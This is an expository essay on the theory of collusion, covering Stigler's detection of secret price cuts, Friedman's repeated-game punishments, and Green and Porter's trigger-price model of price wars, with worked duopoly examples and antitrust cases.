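# Imperfect monitoring and price wars in the theory of collusion

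## Why a collusive agreement has to enforce itself

Collusion is conduct, agreed openly or tacitly, that holds prices above or output below the competitive level. Firms that collude under an explicit agreement form a cartel. Some cartels last for decades, but most don't last that long. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) surveyed the empirical studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many broke up in less than a year, while many others lasted five to ten years or longer.

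A new cartel has to settle on prices and shares, stop its own members from cheating, and keep outsiders from entering the market. Theorists have mostly studied cheating since 1964, when the economist George Stigler asked how firms would detect a secret price cut, meaning a price below the agreed one that rivals do not observe directly. That emphasis is somewhat lopsided, because in the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, entry by outsiders and disputes over how to adjust the agreement broke up more cartels than cheating did. But a cartel needs some way to deal with cheating before it can last long enough to face those other problems.

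### What a firm gains by cheating

In a simple example, two firms (a duopoly) sell an identical product, which they make at zero cost, and each chooses how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output. Their joint profit is highest when they produce 6 units in total, as a monopolist would. The price is then 6 and the joint profit is 36. If they split the output equally, each firm produces 3 units and earns 18.

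Suppose one firm expects its partner to keep to 3 units. If it produces q units, the price is 9 − q and its profit is q(9 − q), which is largest at q = 4.5. Total output rises to 7.5, the price falls to 4.5, and the cheat earns 20.25. The partner still sells its 3 units but earns only 13.5. So the cheat gains 2.25 and costs its partner 4.5. Osborne's *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* finds the same proportion in a duopoly with positive costs, with the honest firm losing about twice what the cheat gains. Joint profit has to fall because the monopoly output had already maximized it.

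Both firms can make this calculation, so neither has reason to trust the other to stay at 3. If one firm produces q, the other's best output is half of 12 − q. Each firm is producing its best output given what the other produces only when both produce 4 units. This is called the Cournot outcome, after the nineteenth-century French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. The price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

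| | Outputs | Price | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| A cheats | 4.5 and 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 | 33.75 |
| Cournot outcome | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

If each of the two firms can produce only 3 or 4 units, they face a prisoner's dilemma. When its partner produces 3, a firm earns 20 by producing 4 and 18 by producing 3. When its partner produces 4, it earns 16 by producing 4 and 15 by producing 3. Each firm therefore does better by producing 4 whatever the other does, but when both produce 4, each earns 16 instead of the 18 it would earn if both produced 3.

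### Why no court will hold them to it

Businesses that face a temptation of this kind usually sign a contract and sue if the other side breaks it, but a cartel cannot. In *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* (1898), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against six makers of cast-iron pipe who had divided up American cities among themselves and fixed the price of each job. For one contract in St. Louis they set a price of $24 a ton, when one member could have delivered the pipe at a profit for $17 or $18. Judge William Howard Taft explained that under the common law such agreements had been void and unenforceable, but not criminal. The other members therefore had no legal remedy against one who undercut them. The antitrust act that Congress passed in 1890 made the agreements punishable. Under its current wording, as reproduced by FindLaw, a corporation risks a fine of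 up to $100 million and an individual up to ten years in prison.

European law also bans collusive agreements and denies them legal force. Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements that fix prices or limit production, and its second paragraph makes any prohibited agreement automatically void. A party can rely on the agreement being void without waiting for the European Commission to find a breach, according to a guide to cartel law published by Mondaq.

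The U.S. Supreme Court applied the principle to a cartel's sales in *Continental Wall Paper Company v. Louis Voight and Sons Company* (1909). The case concerned a joint selling company for manufacturers who, on the facts the court accepted, made more than 98 percent of the country's wallpaper. A dealer owed the company $56,762 for paper it had already received. The court let the dealer keep the paper without paying, because the sale was itself part of the illegal scheme. Each manufacturer had also paid a deposit into a common pool and would forfeit it for breaking the agreement, so the others could punish a cheat without suing.

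Under the pipe makers' agreement, the firm that won a job paid a "bonus" to be divided among the other firms. Their managers told the court that the bonus was meant to curb "the natural disposition of each member to get all the business possible". Such arrangements can reduce the temptation to break an agreement, but they are also promises that no court will enforce. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, call a cartel "self-policing" when keeping to the agreement is in each member's own interest and stays so over time. Game theorists call the setting noncooperative because the players cannot enforce contracts, as Aumann explains in *Repeated Games*, but the players may still cooperate.

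### Friedman's permanent punishment

Firms' future dealings with each other can enforce a collusive agreement in place of a court. Firms in an industry usually meet the same rivals month after month, so a firm that cheats now can expect its rivals to treat it differently later. Friedman (1971) turned this idea into a theory in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. A supergame, now usually called an infinitely repeated game, is the same game played over and over with no final round.

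Under Friedman's strategy, each firm in the duopoly produces 3 units as long as both firms always have, and produces 4 units forever if either ever departs from that. Whether a firm keeps to this strategy depends on how much it cares about later profit. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on a unit of profit next period compared with one now. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 today, and the same profit two periods away is worth 81. The factor can also include the risk that the market disappears. If there is a one in ten chance that it will, the firm reduces the weight on next period's profit by a further tenth.

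A firm that cheats earns 20.25 in place of 18, a gain of 2.25 today. From the next period on it earns 16 in place of 18, a loss of 2 in every period for ever. The present value of that stream of losses is 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which sums to 2δ/(1 − δ). The incentive constraint is the condition that cheating gains a firm no more today than it expects to lose later:

2.25 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying out gives 2.25 ≤ 4.25δ, so δ must be at least 2.25/4.25 = 9/17, or about 0.53. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Networks Problem Set #9* derives the same threshold for the same duopoly in smaller units, with a price of 1 minus total output.

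The threat is believable because carrying it out is in each firm's own interest. Once each firm expects the other to produce 4 units, its best reply is to produce 4 units too. In the paper's introduction, as reprinted in 1989, Friedman argued that the usual notions of threat make no sense in games of this kind and proposed to speak of "temptation" instead. Later economists continued to use the terms "threat" and "punishment".

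A discount factor of 0.53 is very easy to meet. It corresponds to an interest rate of 89 percent per period, where a period is the time that passes before the partner sees the cheating and responds. A firm that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would satisfy the constraint even if its cheating went unnoticed for six years, provided that discovery was then certain. The result also holds if firms set prices instead of quantities. A cheat can then take the whole market by cutting its price slightly, but the punishment is also worse, because price competition drives profit to zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels* gives a critical discount factor of one half for that case.

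Collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. Each firm has a smaller share of the collusive profit to protect and more sales to take from its partners, and the MIT chapter shows that the critical discount factor rises towards 1 as the number of firms grows. In the market used here it is about 0.64 with five firms and 0.75 with ten. Firms below the threshold can still collude partially. Two firms with a discount factor of only 0.25 cannot hold output at 3 units each, but they can hold it at about 3.54 and earn roughly 17.4, since a smaller restriction leaves less to gain by cheating.

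The absence of a final round matters. If both firms know which period is the last, neither can be punished for what it does in that period, so both produce 4. Cheating in the period before then can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin point out in a 1986 paper on repeated games that the only equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end is to defect throughout. Real firms seldom know when their rivalry will end, and Friedman's argument still holds when the end is uncertain.

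A more troubling objection is that the firms may not carry out the punishment once one of them has cheated. Permanent Cournot play also costs the honest firm 2 per period, so it would do better to forgive the cheat and go back to 3 units. If the cheat foresees this, it can take 20.25 now and 18 afterwards, so cheating pays however patient it is. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, studied agreements that have to survive renegotiation, including those in Cournot duopolies, and showed that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. The figure of 9/17 therefore assumes that the firms will not return to the agreement after one has cheated, even when both would profit from doing so.

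It also assumes that the firms have already reached an understanding. The calculation doesn't explain how they settled on 3 units each, when the same strategy could equally support 3.5. Repeated games usually have a great many equilibria. Joseph Farrell made this point to antitrust lawyers in 2023 in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, writing that the theory deals with sticking to a common understanding and enforcing it, and simply assumes that one exists. The incentive constraint identifies only which agreements could last if firms made them.

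### What the firms can see

Friedman's duopoly has perfect monitoring, meaning that each firm sees exactly what the other did. Some markets come close to this. When a public buyer opens sealed bids and announces them, the other firms learn at once if one of them has bid low out of turn. Green and Porter mention makers of high-voltage switchgear, who used a "phases of the moon" system to decide whose turn it was to bid low. Firms in a cartel that has divided up a territory are in much the same position, since each soon learns if a rival is selling in its area.

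Under perfect monitoring, if δ is above 9/17, no firm cheats, so none is punished, and the price stays at 6 in every period. The firms threaten to punish cheating with a price war, by switching to Cournot output, but they never have to carry out the threat. Green and Porter complained that this makes the theory hard to test, because an outsider looking at a record of steady prices may be unable to tell collusion from something close to competition. Real industries do have price wars, and an economist who accepts Friedman's model can explain them only as mistakes or as the end of the cartel. In Green and Porter's own model, price wars occur even though no firm has cheated.

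Letting demand vary makes this possible. Suppose that the 12 in the price formula is only an average, and that neither firm observes its value in a given month. If the price is 4.5, the honest firm's partner may have produced 4.5 units, or both firms may have kept to 3 while weak demand lowered the 12 to 10.5. The honest firm can't tell which happened, because the price is the same in both cases.

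Under imperfect public monitoring, all firms see the same noisy signal of past conduct, such as the market price. Producers of a standard metal that trades at one quoted price are an example. When the price falls, they cannot tell whether a rival has produced more or demand has dropped. But because they all see the same price, they can at least agree beforehand on how low it must fall before they all respond.

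Under private monitoring, each firm sees only its own noisy signal, such as its own sales. Suppose two cement makers negotiate separately with every builder, and one loses a large order. Its rival may have offered a secret discount, or the builder may have postponed the job. The first firm cannot tell which, and the rival does not know that it is under suspicion. If the first firm now cuts its price as a punishment, the rival may mistake the cut for cheating and retaliate. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori 2001) traces the mathematical difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information, and gives collusion under secret price cutting as an example. Green and Porter chose public monitoring partly because it is easier to set out, and acknowledged that a model in which firms watch their own market shares would be closer to what Stigler had in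 mind.

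## Stigler on secret price cuts: inferring cheating from lost customers

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumed that the firms in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, want to collude and earn a monopolist's profit between them. He asked why they often fail, and why they fail more in some markets than in others. He argued that the difference depends on how easily the firms can detect cheating. This can be difficult when, for example, a cement maker loses a large order and cannot tell why.

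### From hidden prices to lost customers

Since secret cheating is profitable, the members of a cartel have to police each other. For Stigler this mostly means detecting discounts, because once the other firms know about a discount, they will match it and the cheat will gain no extra business. If the firms detect discounts slowly or miss many of them, they can set a price only a little above the competitive one, so that there is little to gain by cutting it, or they can collude only in the parts of the market they can watch.

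Firms can't simply look up what their rivals charge. Some cartels have inspected their members' accounts, but a seller can disguise a discount as other favorable terms. Buyers know what they paid, but a buyer who reveals a discount may lose it, and a buyer who never received one may invent one to see whether another supplier will match it.

Rivals hear about some discounts anyway. If p is the chance that some rival hears about any one discount, the chance that no rival hears about any of n discounts is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that a rival hears about at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.01 and a firm gives discounts to 100 customers, the chance that rivals will find out is 0.634. With 1,000 customers, it is 0.99996.

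A firm can hide discounts to large buyers much more easily than discounts to small ones, because it needs to offer fewer of them. Suppose a firm wants to raise its sales by a tenth, and each discount carries a 1 percent risk of discovery. If one buyer takes the whole amount, the firm's risk is 1 percent, but if it has to split the amount equally among a hundred buyers, the risk is 63 percent. Stigler therefore predicted that small shops would pay the agreed price while chain stores and industrial buyers got secret discounts, and he left small buyers out of the rest of his analysis.

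With large buyers, the firms have to rely on circumstantial evidence of cheating. A discount helps the cheat only if it wins orders, so successful cheating always moves some business from one seller to another. But buyers also change suppliers for reasons unrelated to price. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, imagine six honest sellers and 60 buyers who each roll a die every week to choose a seller. Each seller averages ten orders a week, but gets fewer than eight in roughly one week in five. A seller who accused a rival after every such week would soon wreck the agreement.

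### The test of lost customers

Stigler proposed a statistical test to distinguish cheating from bad luck. For example, ten sellers might share a hundred regular buyers of equal size, ten each. In each round of orders, a buyer returns to its usual supplier with 90 percent probability and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random.

If nobody cheats, a firm loses an average of one of its ten customers per round. The number lost has a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of √(10 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.95. The firm becomes suspicious when its losses exceed the average by more than one standard deviation, or when it loses more than 1.95 customers in a round.

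The firm then looks at where its lost customers went. If 1.95 customers spread at random over nine rivals, each rival gets 0.22 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The firm suspects any rival that gets more than 0.655, which is one standard deviation above this average. An honest rival would normally pick up 0.111 customers from this firm, so a cheat can take another 0.544 before the firm suspects it. Since the cheat usually has ten customers, that adds 5.4 percent to its sales. It can do the same to each of its nine rivals, for a total gain of about 49 percent.

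With N buyers, S sellers and a probability r that a buyer returns, the gain from each rival, as a share of the cheat's normal sales, is

[θ(1 − r) + √((S/N)(S − 2)(1 − r)(1 + θ))] / (S − 1), where θ = √(rS / ((1 − r)N)).

In the 2010 reprint, the formula above the table of results has N instead of S in the numerator of S/N, but the table's entry for this case fits the formula given here.

The gain from each rival hardly depends on the number of sellers, but a firm with more rivals can take customers from more of them. With a hundred buyers and 90 percent loyalty, a cheat can gain 4.2 percent in total when there are two sellers, about 22 percent when there are five and about 105 percent when there are twenty. This is why, on Stigler's account, large groups of firms cannot collude. Having more buyers helps the cartel because chance matters less in large numbers. With ten sellers and 400 buyers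 instead of 100, the gain from each rival falls from 5.4 to 2.4 percent. Buyers who move their orders around hurt the cartel, because they make it easier for a seller to hide the discounts it offers them. If only 70 percent of buyers return, the gain from each rival is 8.2 percent.

### False alarms and missed cheats

A test of this kind can raise a false alarm, which sets off punishment although no one cheated. For example, a firm may lose three customers through bad luck and blame an honest rival. The test can also miss a cheat, when a firm wins customers with secret discounts but no rival loses enough of them to become suspicious.

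Stigler put the chance that an honest rival fails both parts of his test at about 10 percent, roughly 30 percent times 30 percent. But 30 percent is about the chance of a result more than one standard deviation from the average in either direction, and only unusually high results cause suspicion here. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a result more than one standard deviation above the average is about 16 percent, so the chance of failing both parts is about 2.5 percent.

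The normal curve is also a poor approximation in so small a market, because customers come in whole numbers. A firm with ten customers becomes suspicious when it loses two, and it then suspects any rival that picked up even one of them. A given honest rival has about a 6 percent chance of being suspected in each round. But the lost customers must have gone to some of the firm's nine rivals, so it will wrongly suspect at least one rival in about 26 percent of rounds.

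If the firms raised the threshold to two standard deviations in both parts of the test, a firm would wrongly suspect someone in only about 2.5 percent of rounds. But a cheat could take 12.8 percent from each rival and more than double its sales without being suspected. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so the firms need more information to reduce both.

Firms can get some evidence of cheating by waiting, since a loss of customers that could easily be chance in one round is less likely to be chance if it continues for many. Stigler thought this would help little unless buyers ordered often. Waiting also lengthens the detection lag, the time between when a firm breaks the agreement and when the others discover it, and the cheating firm keeps its extra sales in the meantime.

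Other customers provide less evidence. A firm that normally keeps nine out of ten regular buyers could use secret discounts to keep all ten without looking suspicious. New buyers are a bigger problem for the cartel, since they have no usual supplier. If ten of them enter the market in a year, each firm expects to win one. Even if the firms pool their information and suspect any firm whose count of new buyers is two standard deviations above the average, a cheat can win almost two more than its share, equal to 17 percent of its normal sales.

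### Pooling information and the Herfindahl index

Pooling figures helps more with regular customers. Nine of the ten firms together have 90 customers and expect to lose nine per round. The standard deviation of their combined losses is 2.85, only three times that of a single firm, because one firm's bad luck partly cancels another's good luck. Any customers the nine lose as a group must have gone to the tenth firm, so it can take only 2.85 extra customers before the others suspect it. That is 28.5 percent of its sales (the text of Stigler's article has 28.9) instead of about 49 percent. However, one of the firms supplying figures may itself be cheating.

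One large firm with 90 customers would have the same information as the nine small ones, so it matters how the market is divided. Suppose each of n new buyers chooses a firm with a probability equal to that firm's market share, s. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number of buyers the firm wins is n·s(1 − s). Adding this up over all firms gives n(1 − H), where H, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squared market shares. Ten equal firms have an H of 0.1. If one firm has 70 percent of the market and three others have 10 percent each, H is 0.52. The higher H is, the less sales vary by chance and the easier it is to notice a cheat.

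This gave antitrust authorities a reason to prefer the index to simpler measures, such as the combined share of the four largest firms. Carlton and Peltzman suspect that William Baxter, who ran the U.S. Justice Department's antitrust division, used it in the 1982 merger guidelines because he admired Stigler's work. They also point out that the derivation concerns only how well firms can detect cheating, and that Stigler did not show prices depend on the index.

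### Which agreements should hold

If collusion fails because prices are hidden, it should work best against buyers who publish what they pay, as governments often do by opening sealed bids in public. This procedure is meant to get taxpayers a low price, but it helps suppliers keep the price high. Governments do not always pay collusive prices, however, and Stigler's partial explanation was that they usually buy too little of a product to make collusion worth the trouble.

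Collusion should work badly when the important buyers keep changing. A company that commissions a single office block has no usual contractor to leave, so the firms that lose the job cannot tell whether the winner undercut them unless the bidding is open.

Firms can avoid having to infer cheating by fixing market shares. A firm whose share cannot rise gains nothing by cutting its price, because it can sell more only if the whole industry sells more, at a price below the most profitable one. Stigler considered this the ideal method if the firms could inspect each other's output and had a formula for making up departures from their quotas. Assigning every buyer to one seller works almost as well. But payments between firms, records of output, and a division of customers are all good evidence for a prosecutor. Stigler concluded that antitrust law deprives cartels of their best methods of enforcement.

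### Newspapers, radio, profits and steel

The article's evidence is mostly about the number of sellers. In 53 American cities in 1939, newspaper advertising rates, adjusted for circulation, were about 5 percent above average where there was one evening paper and about 5 percent below average where there were two. Stigler described rates in cities with one evening paper and an independent morning paper as about midway between these, but in his figures they were about 4 percent below average, close to the rates in cities with two evening papers. This estimate is rough because there were only ten such cities.

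Using data on 345 AM radio stations in four Midwestern states in 1961, Stigler estimated that a 1 percent increase in the number of stations in a county lowered advertising rates by about 0.07 percent. Doubling the number would lower rates by about 5 percent, though the standard error is large enough that the true effect could be zero. He took both results as consistent with his theory, since it makes the number of rivals only one influence among several, but they are equally consistent with many other theories.

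Stigler compared 17 industries and found that profits were higher where concentration was higher. The rank correlation between the Herfindahl index and the return on shareholders' capital was 0.69, where 1 would mean the two rankings agree exactly. The relationship seemed to disappear in industries with an index below 0.25. Stigler acknowledged that this supported his theory only in the sense that it supported any theory in which competition increases with the number of firms.

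His figures on steel are closer to the point, because they record how far actual prices fell below list prices in the second quarter of 1939. Here are the eight products, from the least to the most concentrated:

| Steel product | Herfindahl index, 1938 | Average discount from list price, 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-rolled strip | 0.055 | 8.8% |
| Hot-rolled sheets | 0.090 | 8.3% |
| Cold-rolled sheets | 0.096 | 5.8% |
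| Cold-finished bars | 0.096 | 0.9% |
| Hot-rolled strip | 0.107 | 8.5% |
| Merchant bars | 0.152 | 1.2% |
| Plates | 0.174 | 2.6% |
| Structural shapes | 0.328 | 3.2% |

In the table, discounts tend to be smaller where the industry is more concentrated, with a rank correlation of about −0.55. Stigler wrote that they were generally larger, which would count against his theory, but this is probably a slip, because the exceptions he listed make sense only if discounts fall with concentration. For instance, he described the price of structural shapes, the most concentrated product, as lower than the general relationship would suggest. If discounts rose with concentration, structural shapes should have had the largest discount, and their actual discount of 3.2 percent would have made their price surprisingly high. The steel figures therefore favour the theory, although a correlation of this size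 among eight products could easily be chance.

The government study behind these figures also reported that very large users of steel got bigger reductions than small ones, often because mills bid against each other for the volume. One company that bought more than 2 percent of the country's hot- and cold-rolled sheets refused to disclose its prices, to protect its suppliers. One would expect this if sellers gave their secret discounts to large buyers, but large orders may also be cheaper to fill.

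Stigler called his evidence "fairly favorable" but added that it did "not constitute strong support". Carlton and Peltzman are more critical. They argue that economists already knew in 1964 that concentration affects prices, and that the tests largely miss what was new in the theory, the conditions that make price cuts hard to detect. The laboratory experiment in *Collusion with secret price cuts* tested these conditions more directly by varying what the players knew. Players with imperfect information colluded less than those with perfect information, as the theory predicts. But they seemed to settle on the outcome of an unrepeated game and made little use of the strategy of colluding until a bad result triggers a punishment.

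### Why anyone would follow the rule

The main objection to the theory is that suspicion follows a fixed statistical rule. Stigler had the firms become suspicious at one standard deviation to simplify the arithmetic, and he did not show that they would choose that threshold. His tables measure how much a firm can sell by cheating unnoticed but not what it loses if the others notice, so they cannot establish whether cheating is profitable. If rivals only match the discount, as he suggested, the cheat keeps what it has already gained and may as well try again later. Friedman's incentive constraint, published seven years after Stigler's theory, compares the gain with the loss. Carlton and Peltzman believe Stigler had such a comparison in mind, but they agree that he never specified the punishment.

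Whether firms can deter secret price cuts depends on the punishment they choose. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, analysed a repeated game in which, as in Stigler's account, firms see each other's sales but not prices. Suppose two firms start a price war whenever either one's market share exceeds 70 percent. If one secretly cuts its price a little, its own share is more likely to pass 70 percent, but its rival's share is less likely to. When total demand does not depend on price, the two effects cancel exactly, so a small cut does not make a price war more likely and the threat of one does not deter it. Collusion can survive if firms that sold more than their quota pay those that sold less, which is close to the formula Stigler recommended for market-share agreements.

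It is also unclear why a firm would punish anyone. If the test deters all cheating, a firm that loses three customers should conclude that it was unlucky, and a price war would only cost it money. But if firms ignore lost customers, cheating becomes safe and the agreement collapses. Green and Porter later showed that firms can have good reason to start a price war even when they know no one has cheated.

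## Green and Porter: price wars when no one has cheated

Green and Porter's model combines Stigler's problem, that firms cannot see whether a rival is cheating, with Friedman's incentive constraint. The firms watch a market price that depends partly on chance, and whenever it falls too low they all fight a price war for a fixed time. The war is a punishment for cheating, but in equilibrium no firm cheats, so every war starts because chance has pushed the price down.

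### The industry and the agreement

The model applies to an industry with four features. First, the industry has to be stable enough over time for firms to form accurate expectations about it. Second, output has to be the only thing a firm chooses. Firms that sold different products or served different regions might be able to retaliate against a single suspect, but when they all sell the same product at the same price, a price war hurts everyone. Third, everything except each firm's own output has to be public, including costs and the market price, because the firms must all know whether they are colluding or at war. Fourth, the price has to be imperfect evidence of what the firms did. This excludes industries with a few publicly announced contracts and those in which firms receive accurate, current figures on market shares. Green and Porter acknowledged that these assumptions are restrictive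 but thought American rail freight in the 1880s met them quite well.

In each period, every firm chooses its output without seeing what the others choose. The market price is the price buyers would pay for the total output in an average period, multiplied by a random demand shock with an average of 1. The shock is independent from one period to the next, so weak demand this month does not make weak demand next month more likely. This simplification fits durable goods poorly.

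The firms agree on a restricted output for each firm, a trigger price, and the length of a price war, T. Each firm produces its restricted output until the market price falls below the trigger. That starts a price war, in which all the firms produce their Cournot outputs for the next T periods, whatever happens to the price, and then return to their restricted outputs.

### What the agreement is worth

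Let G be a firm's expected profit in a normal period, N its expected profit in a period of Cournot output, and φ the probability that the price falls below the trigger in a normal period. As before, δ is the discount factor. The value of the agreement to the firm at the start of a normal period, V, is then

V = G + (1 − φ)δV + φ(δN + δ²N + … + δ^T N + δ^(T+1) V)

The firm earns G now. With probability 1 − φ the price stays above the trigger and the next period is normal too, so the firm again has V, discounted by one period. With probability φ it earns N in each of the next T periods and gets V back only after the war. Solving for V gives

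V = N/(1 − δ) + (G − N)/(1 − δ + φ(δ − δ^(T+1)))

The first term is the value of producing the Cournot output forever. The second is the value of collusion. Without wars, the firm would earn an extra G − N every period, with a present value of (G − N)/(1 − δ). The possibility of war adds φ(δ − δ^(T+1)) to the denominator, so collusion is worth less when wars are more frequent or last longer.

A firm that secretly produces a little more changes two things. It raises its own expected profit in the current period, and it lowers the price that the market would reach with average demand, so that a milder shock is enough to push the price below the trigger. Write G′ for the extra profit per unit of extra output and φ′ for the increase in the probability of war per unit. The agreed output is the firm's best choice only if

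G′ = φ′ × (δ − δ^(T+1))(G − N)/(1 − δ + φ(δ − δ^(T+1)))

The fraction on the right is the present value of what the firm loses if a price war starts. The condition therefore requires the gain from producing one more unit today to equal the resulting increase in the probability of a war times that loss. It has to hold for every firm at once.

Suppose the two firms, which face a price of 12 minus total output, agree to produce 3 units each, so the price averages 6. The demand shock is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the trigger price is 4.8, and the discount factor is 0.99. If both firms keep to the agreement, the price has a 2.3 percent chance of falling below 4.8 in each normal period.

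When each firm produces 3 units, extra output earns a firm 3 per unit and raises the probability of war by about 0.072 per unit. To deter extra output, a war has to cost each firm 3/0.072, or about 41.7. Each firm loses 2 per period during a war, because it earns 16 instead of 18. If the firms could otherwise expect to collude forever, a war of about 24 periods would cost that much. But another bad shock would probably have started a war before long, so avoiding this one is worth less, and the war has to last about 51 periods.

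With a war of that length, a firm that produces 3.1 units gains 0.29 now. But it also raises the probability of war from 2.3 to 3.1 percent, which lowers its expected future profit by 0.35, so it does better to stay at 3.

### Why the firms fight anyway

When the condition holds, no firm wants to produce more than its agreed output. Every firm can work this out because it knows the others' costs and the terms of the agreement. So when the price falls below the trigger, the firms know that the cause was weak demand and not cheating, but they still start a price war.

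As in Friedman's theory, no firm can gain by being the only one to stay out of the war. But this does not explain why the firms expect a war, when they could all disregard the low price and keep colluding.

The firms can't ignore a low price, because one caused by cheating looks the same as one caused by weak demand. If they excused low prices whenever they believed that everyone had been honest, they would excuse all of them, and producing more would no longer risk a price war. Each firm in the duopoly would then want to produce 4.5 units instead of 3, and would expect the other to want the same. They keep to 3 units only because a low price always leads to a price war.

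Stigler's firms look for a culprit, and Green and Porter note that his theory seems to treat the cartel as a policeman who punishes offenders. They prefer to treat collusion as a design problem, in which the firms look for the most profitable arrangement that each will follow out of self-interest. The price war is then a cost of running that arrangement. This also explains why a firm would punish anyone when it knows that its test deters all cheating, a question Stigler's theory left open.

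### Why the best agreement gives up some profit

Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, showed that firms choosing the terms of their agreement should in general produce more than the monopoly output in normal periods. Joint profit is at its maximum at the monopoly output, so a small increase in output barely reduces it. But the increase noticeably reduces what each firm can gain by cheating, so the firms can deter cheating with shorter or rarer wars.

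In the duopoly, if each firm produces 3.25 units, its expected profit in a normal period is 17.875, only 0.125 below what it earns at 3 units. The gain from extra output falls from 3 to 2.25 per unit. If the trigger price is still 20 percent below the average price, a war has to last about 27 periods instead of 51, and the firms spend 38 percent of the time at war instead of 54 percent. Each firm's discounted average profit rises from 17.05 to 17.22 per period, compared with 18 under perfect monitoring.

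Porter also found that the total output that is best for the cartel never falls when there are more firms or when demand is more variable. As the number of firms grows, this output approaches the Cournot level, which is what firms would produce without colluding. Noise in demand therefore lowers a cartel's profits both by causing price wars and by making its members restrict output less between wars.

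### A version with prices

The arithmetic is easier if firms set prices and each period either has buyers or has none. Two firms sell an identical product at the same unit cost. Buyers go to the cheaper firm, and the firms split the market equally if they charge the same price. With probability α, there are no buyers in a given period. Otherwise a monopolist would earn 100, so two firms that both charge the monopoly price earn 50 each.

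A firm sees only its own sales, as in Stigler's account. If it sells nothing, it cannot tell whether there were no buyers or its rival took them all. But both firms know when at least one of them has sold nothing. If there were no buyers, each sees that it made no sales, and if one firm undercut the other, the firm that undercut knows its rival had no customers. They can therefore agree to charge the monopoly price until a firm sells nothing, then to charge no more than their costs for T periods, and then to return to the monopoly price.

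Let V be the value of the agreement to each firm in a normal period and W its value at the start of a war. The firms earn nothing during a war, so W = δ^T V. In a normal period,

V = (1 − α)(50 + δV) + αδW

A firm that slightly undercuts its rival earns almost 100 instead of 50 if there are buyers, but a war then follows. If there are no buyers, a war follows whether or not it cheated. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if the loss from a war that starts next period is at least as large as the gain now, that is, if δ(V − W) ≥ 50.

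Substituting W = δ^T V into the equation for V gives V = 50(1 − α)/(1 − (1 − α)δ − αδ^(T+1)). With this value of V, the condition δ(1 − δ^T)V ≥ 50 becomes

2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1

If slumps never occur, α is 0, and the condition for a permanent war reduces to the usual threshold of one half for two firms that compete on price.

Suppose α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. The left side is then 1.62 − 0.8 × 0.9^(T+1), which equals 0.90 with no war, 0.972 with a one-period war and 1.037 with a two-period war. Two periods are therefore enough. A slump comes once in ten normal periods on average, so the firms spend two periods out of every twelve at war, or one in six.

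The value of the agreement, V, is about 384. With perfect monitoring the firms could ignore slumps and the agreement would be worth 450, so imperfect monitoring lowers its value by about 15 percent. A permanent war would also deter cheating, but it would reduce V to 237. Friedman's firms can threaten endless punishment because they never have to carry it out. These firms will have to fight sooner or later, so they should choose the shortest war that deters cheating.

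More frequent slumps make collusion less valuable, as the following figures for a discount factor of 0.9 show.

| Probability of no demand | Shortest sufficient war | Share of time at war | Value lost compared with perfect monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 periods | 17% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 2 periods | 29% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 4 periods | 55% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 8 periods | 76% | 67% |

If the probability of a slump is above 4/9, or about 0.44, even a permanent war cannot sustain collusion. The firms can expect a slump to end their collusion soon anyway, so each would rather take the whole market while there are buyers. More patient firms can tolerate more frequent slumps, but only if α is below one half. If α is one half or more, 2α − 1 is not negative, and δ^(T+1) is never larger than δ, so the left side of the condition is at most 2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ = δ. Since δ is less than 1, the condition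 fails for a war of any length.

### Would they call off the war?

At the start of a two-period war, each firm in this example expects to earn 311 in present value, compared with 384 if both went straight back to the monopoly price. Both know that nobody has cheated, so neither has a grievance. Firms in Green and Porter's model face this temptation to skip the war after every slump, whereas firms in Friedman's duopoly would face it only after someone had cheated, which does not happen in equilibrium. If firms regularly give in, a low price no longer leads to a war and the agreement collapses.

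Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes a course of play that is worse for both players than another course it prescribes in different circumstances. A trigger-price agreement fails this test, since a war followed by collusion is worse for both firms than immediate collusion. Players who can see each other's actions can sometimes avoid the problem with a punishment that leaves the honest player at least as well off as before, and so with no reason to forgive. But firms that see only a market price don't know whom to punish, and in Green and Porter's industry they couldn't punish one firm alone even if they did.

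The experimental evidence is less discouraging for cartels. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, had pairs of subjects play a pricing game with two periods. If both chose the high price in the first period, they earned 60 each, but a player who undercut a high price with a medium one earned 114. In the second period, they could settle on high, medium or low prices, which earned them 120, 90 or 30 each. A threat to move from high to low prices was enough to deter cheating, because the loss of 90 exceeded the gain of 54, but a threat to move only to medium prices was too weak, because the loss was just 30.

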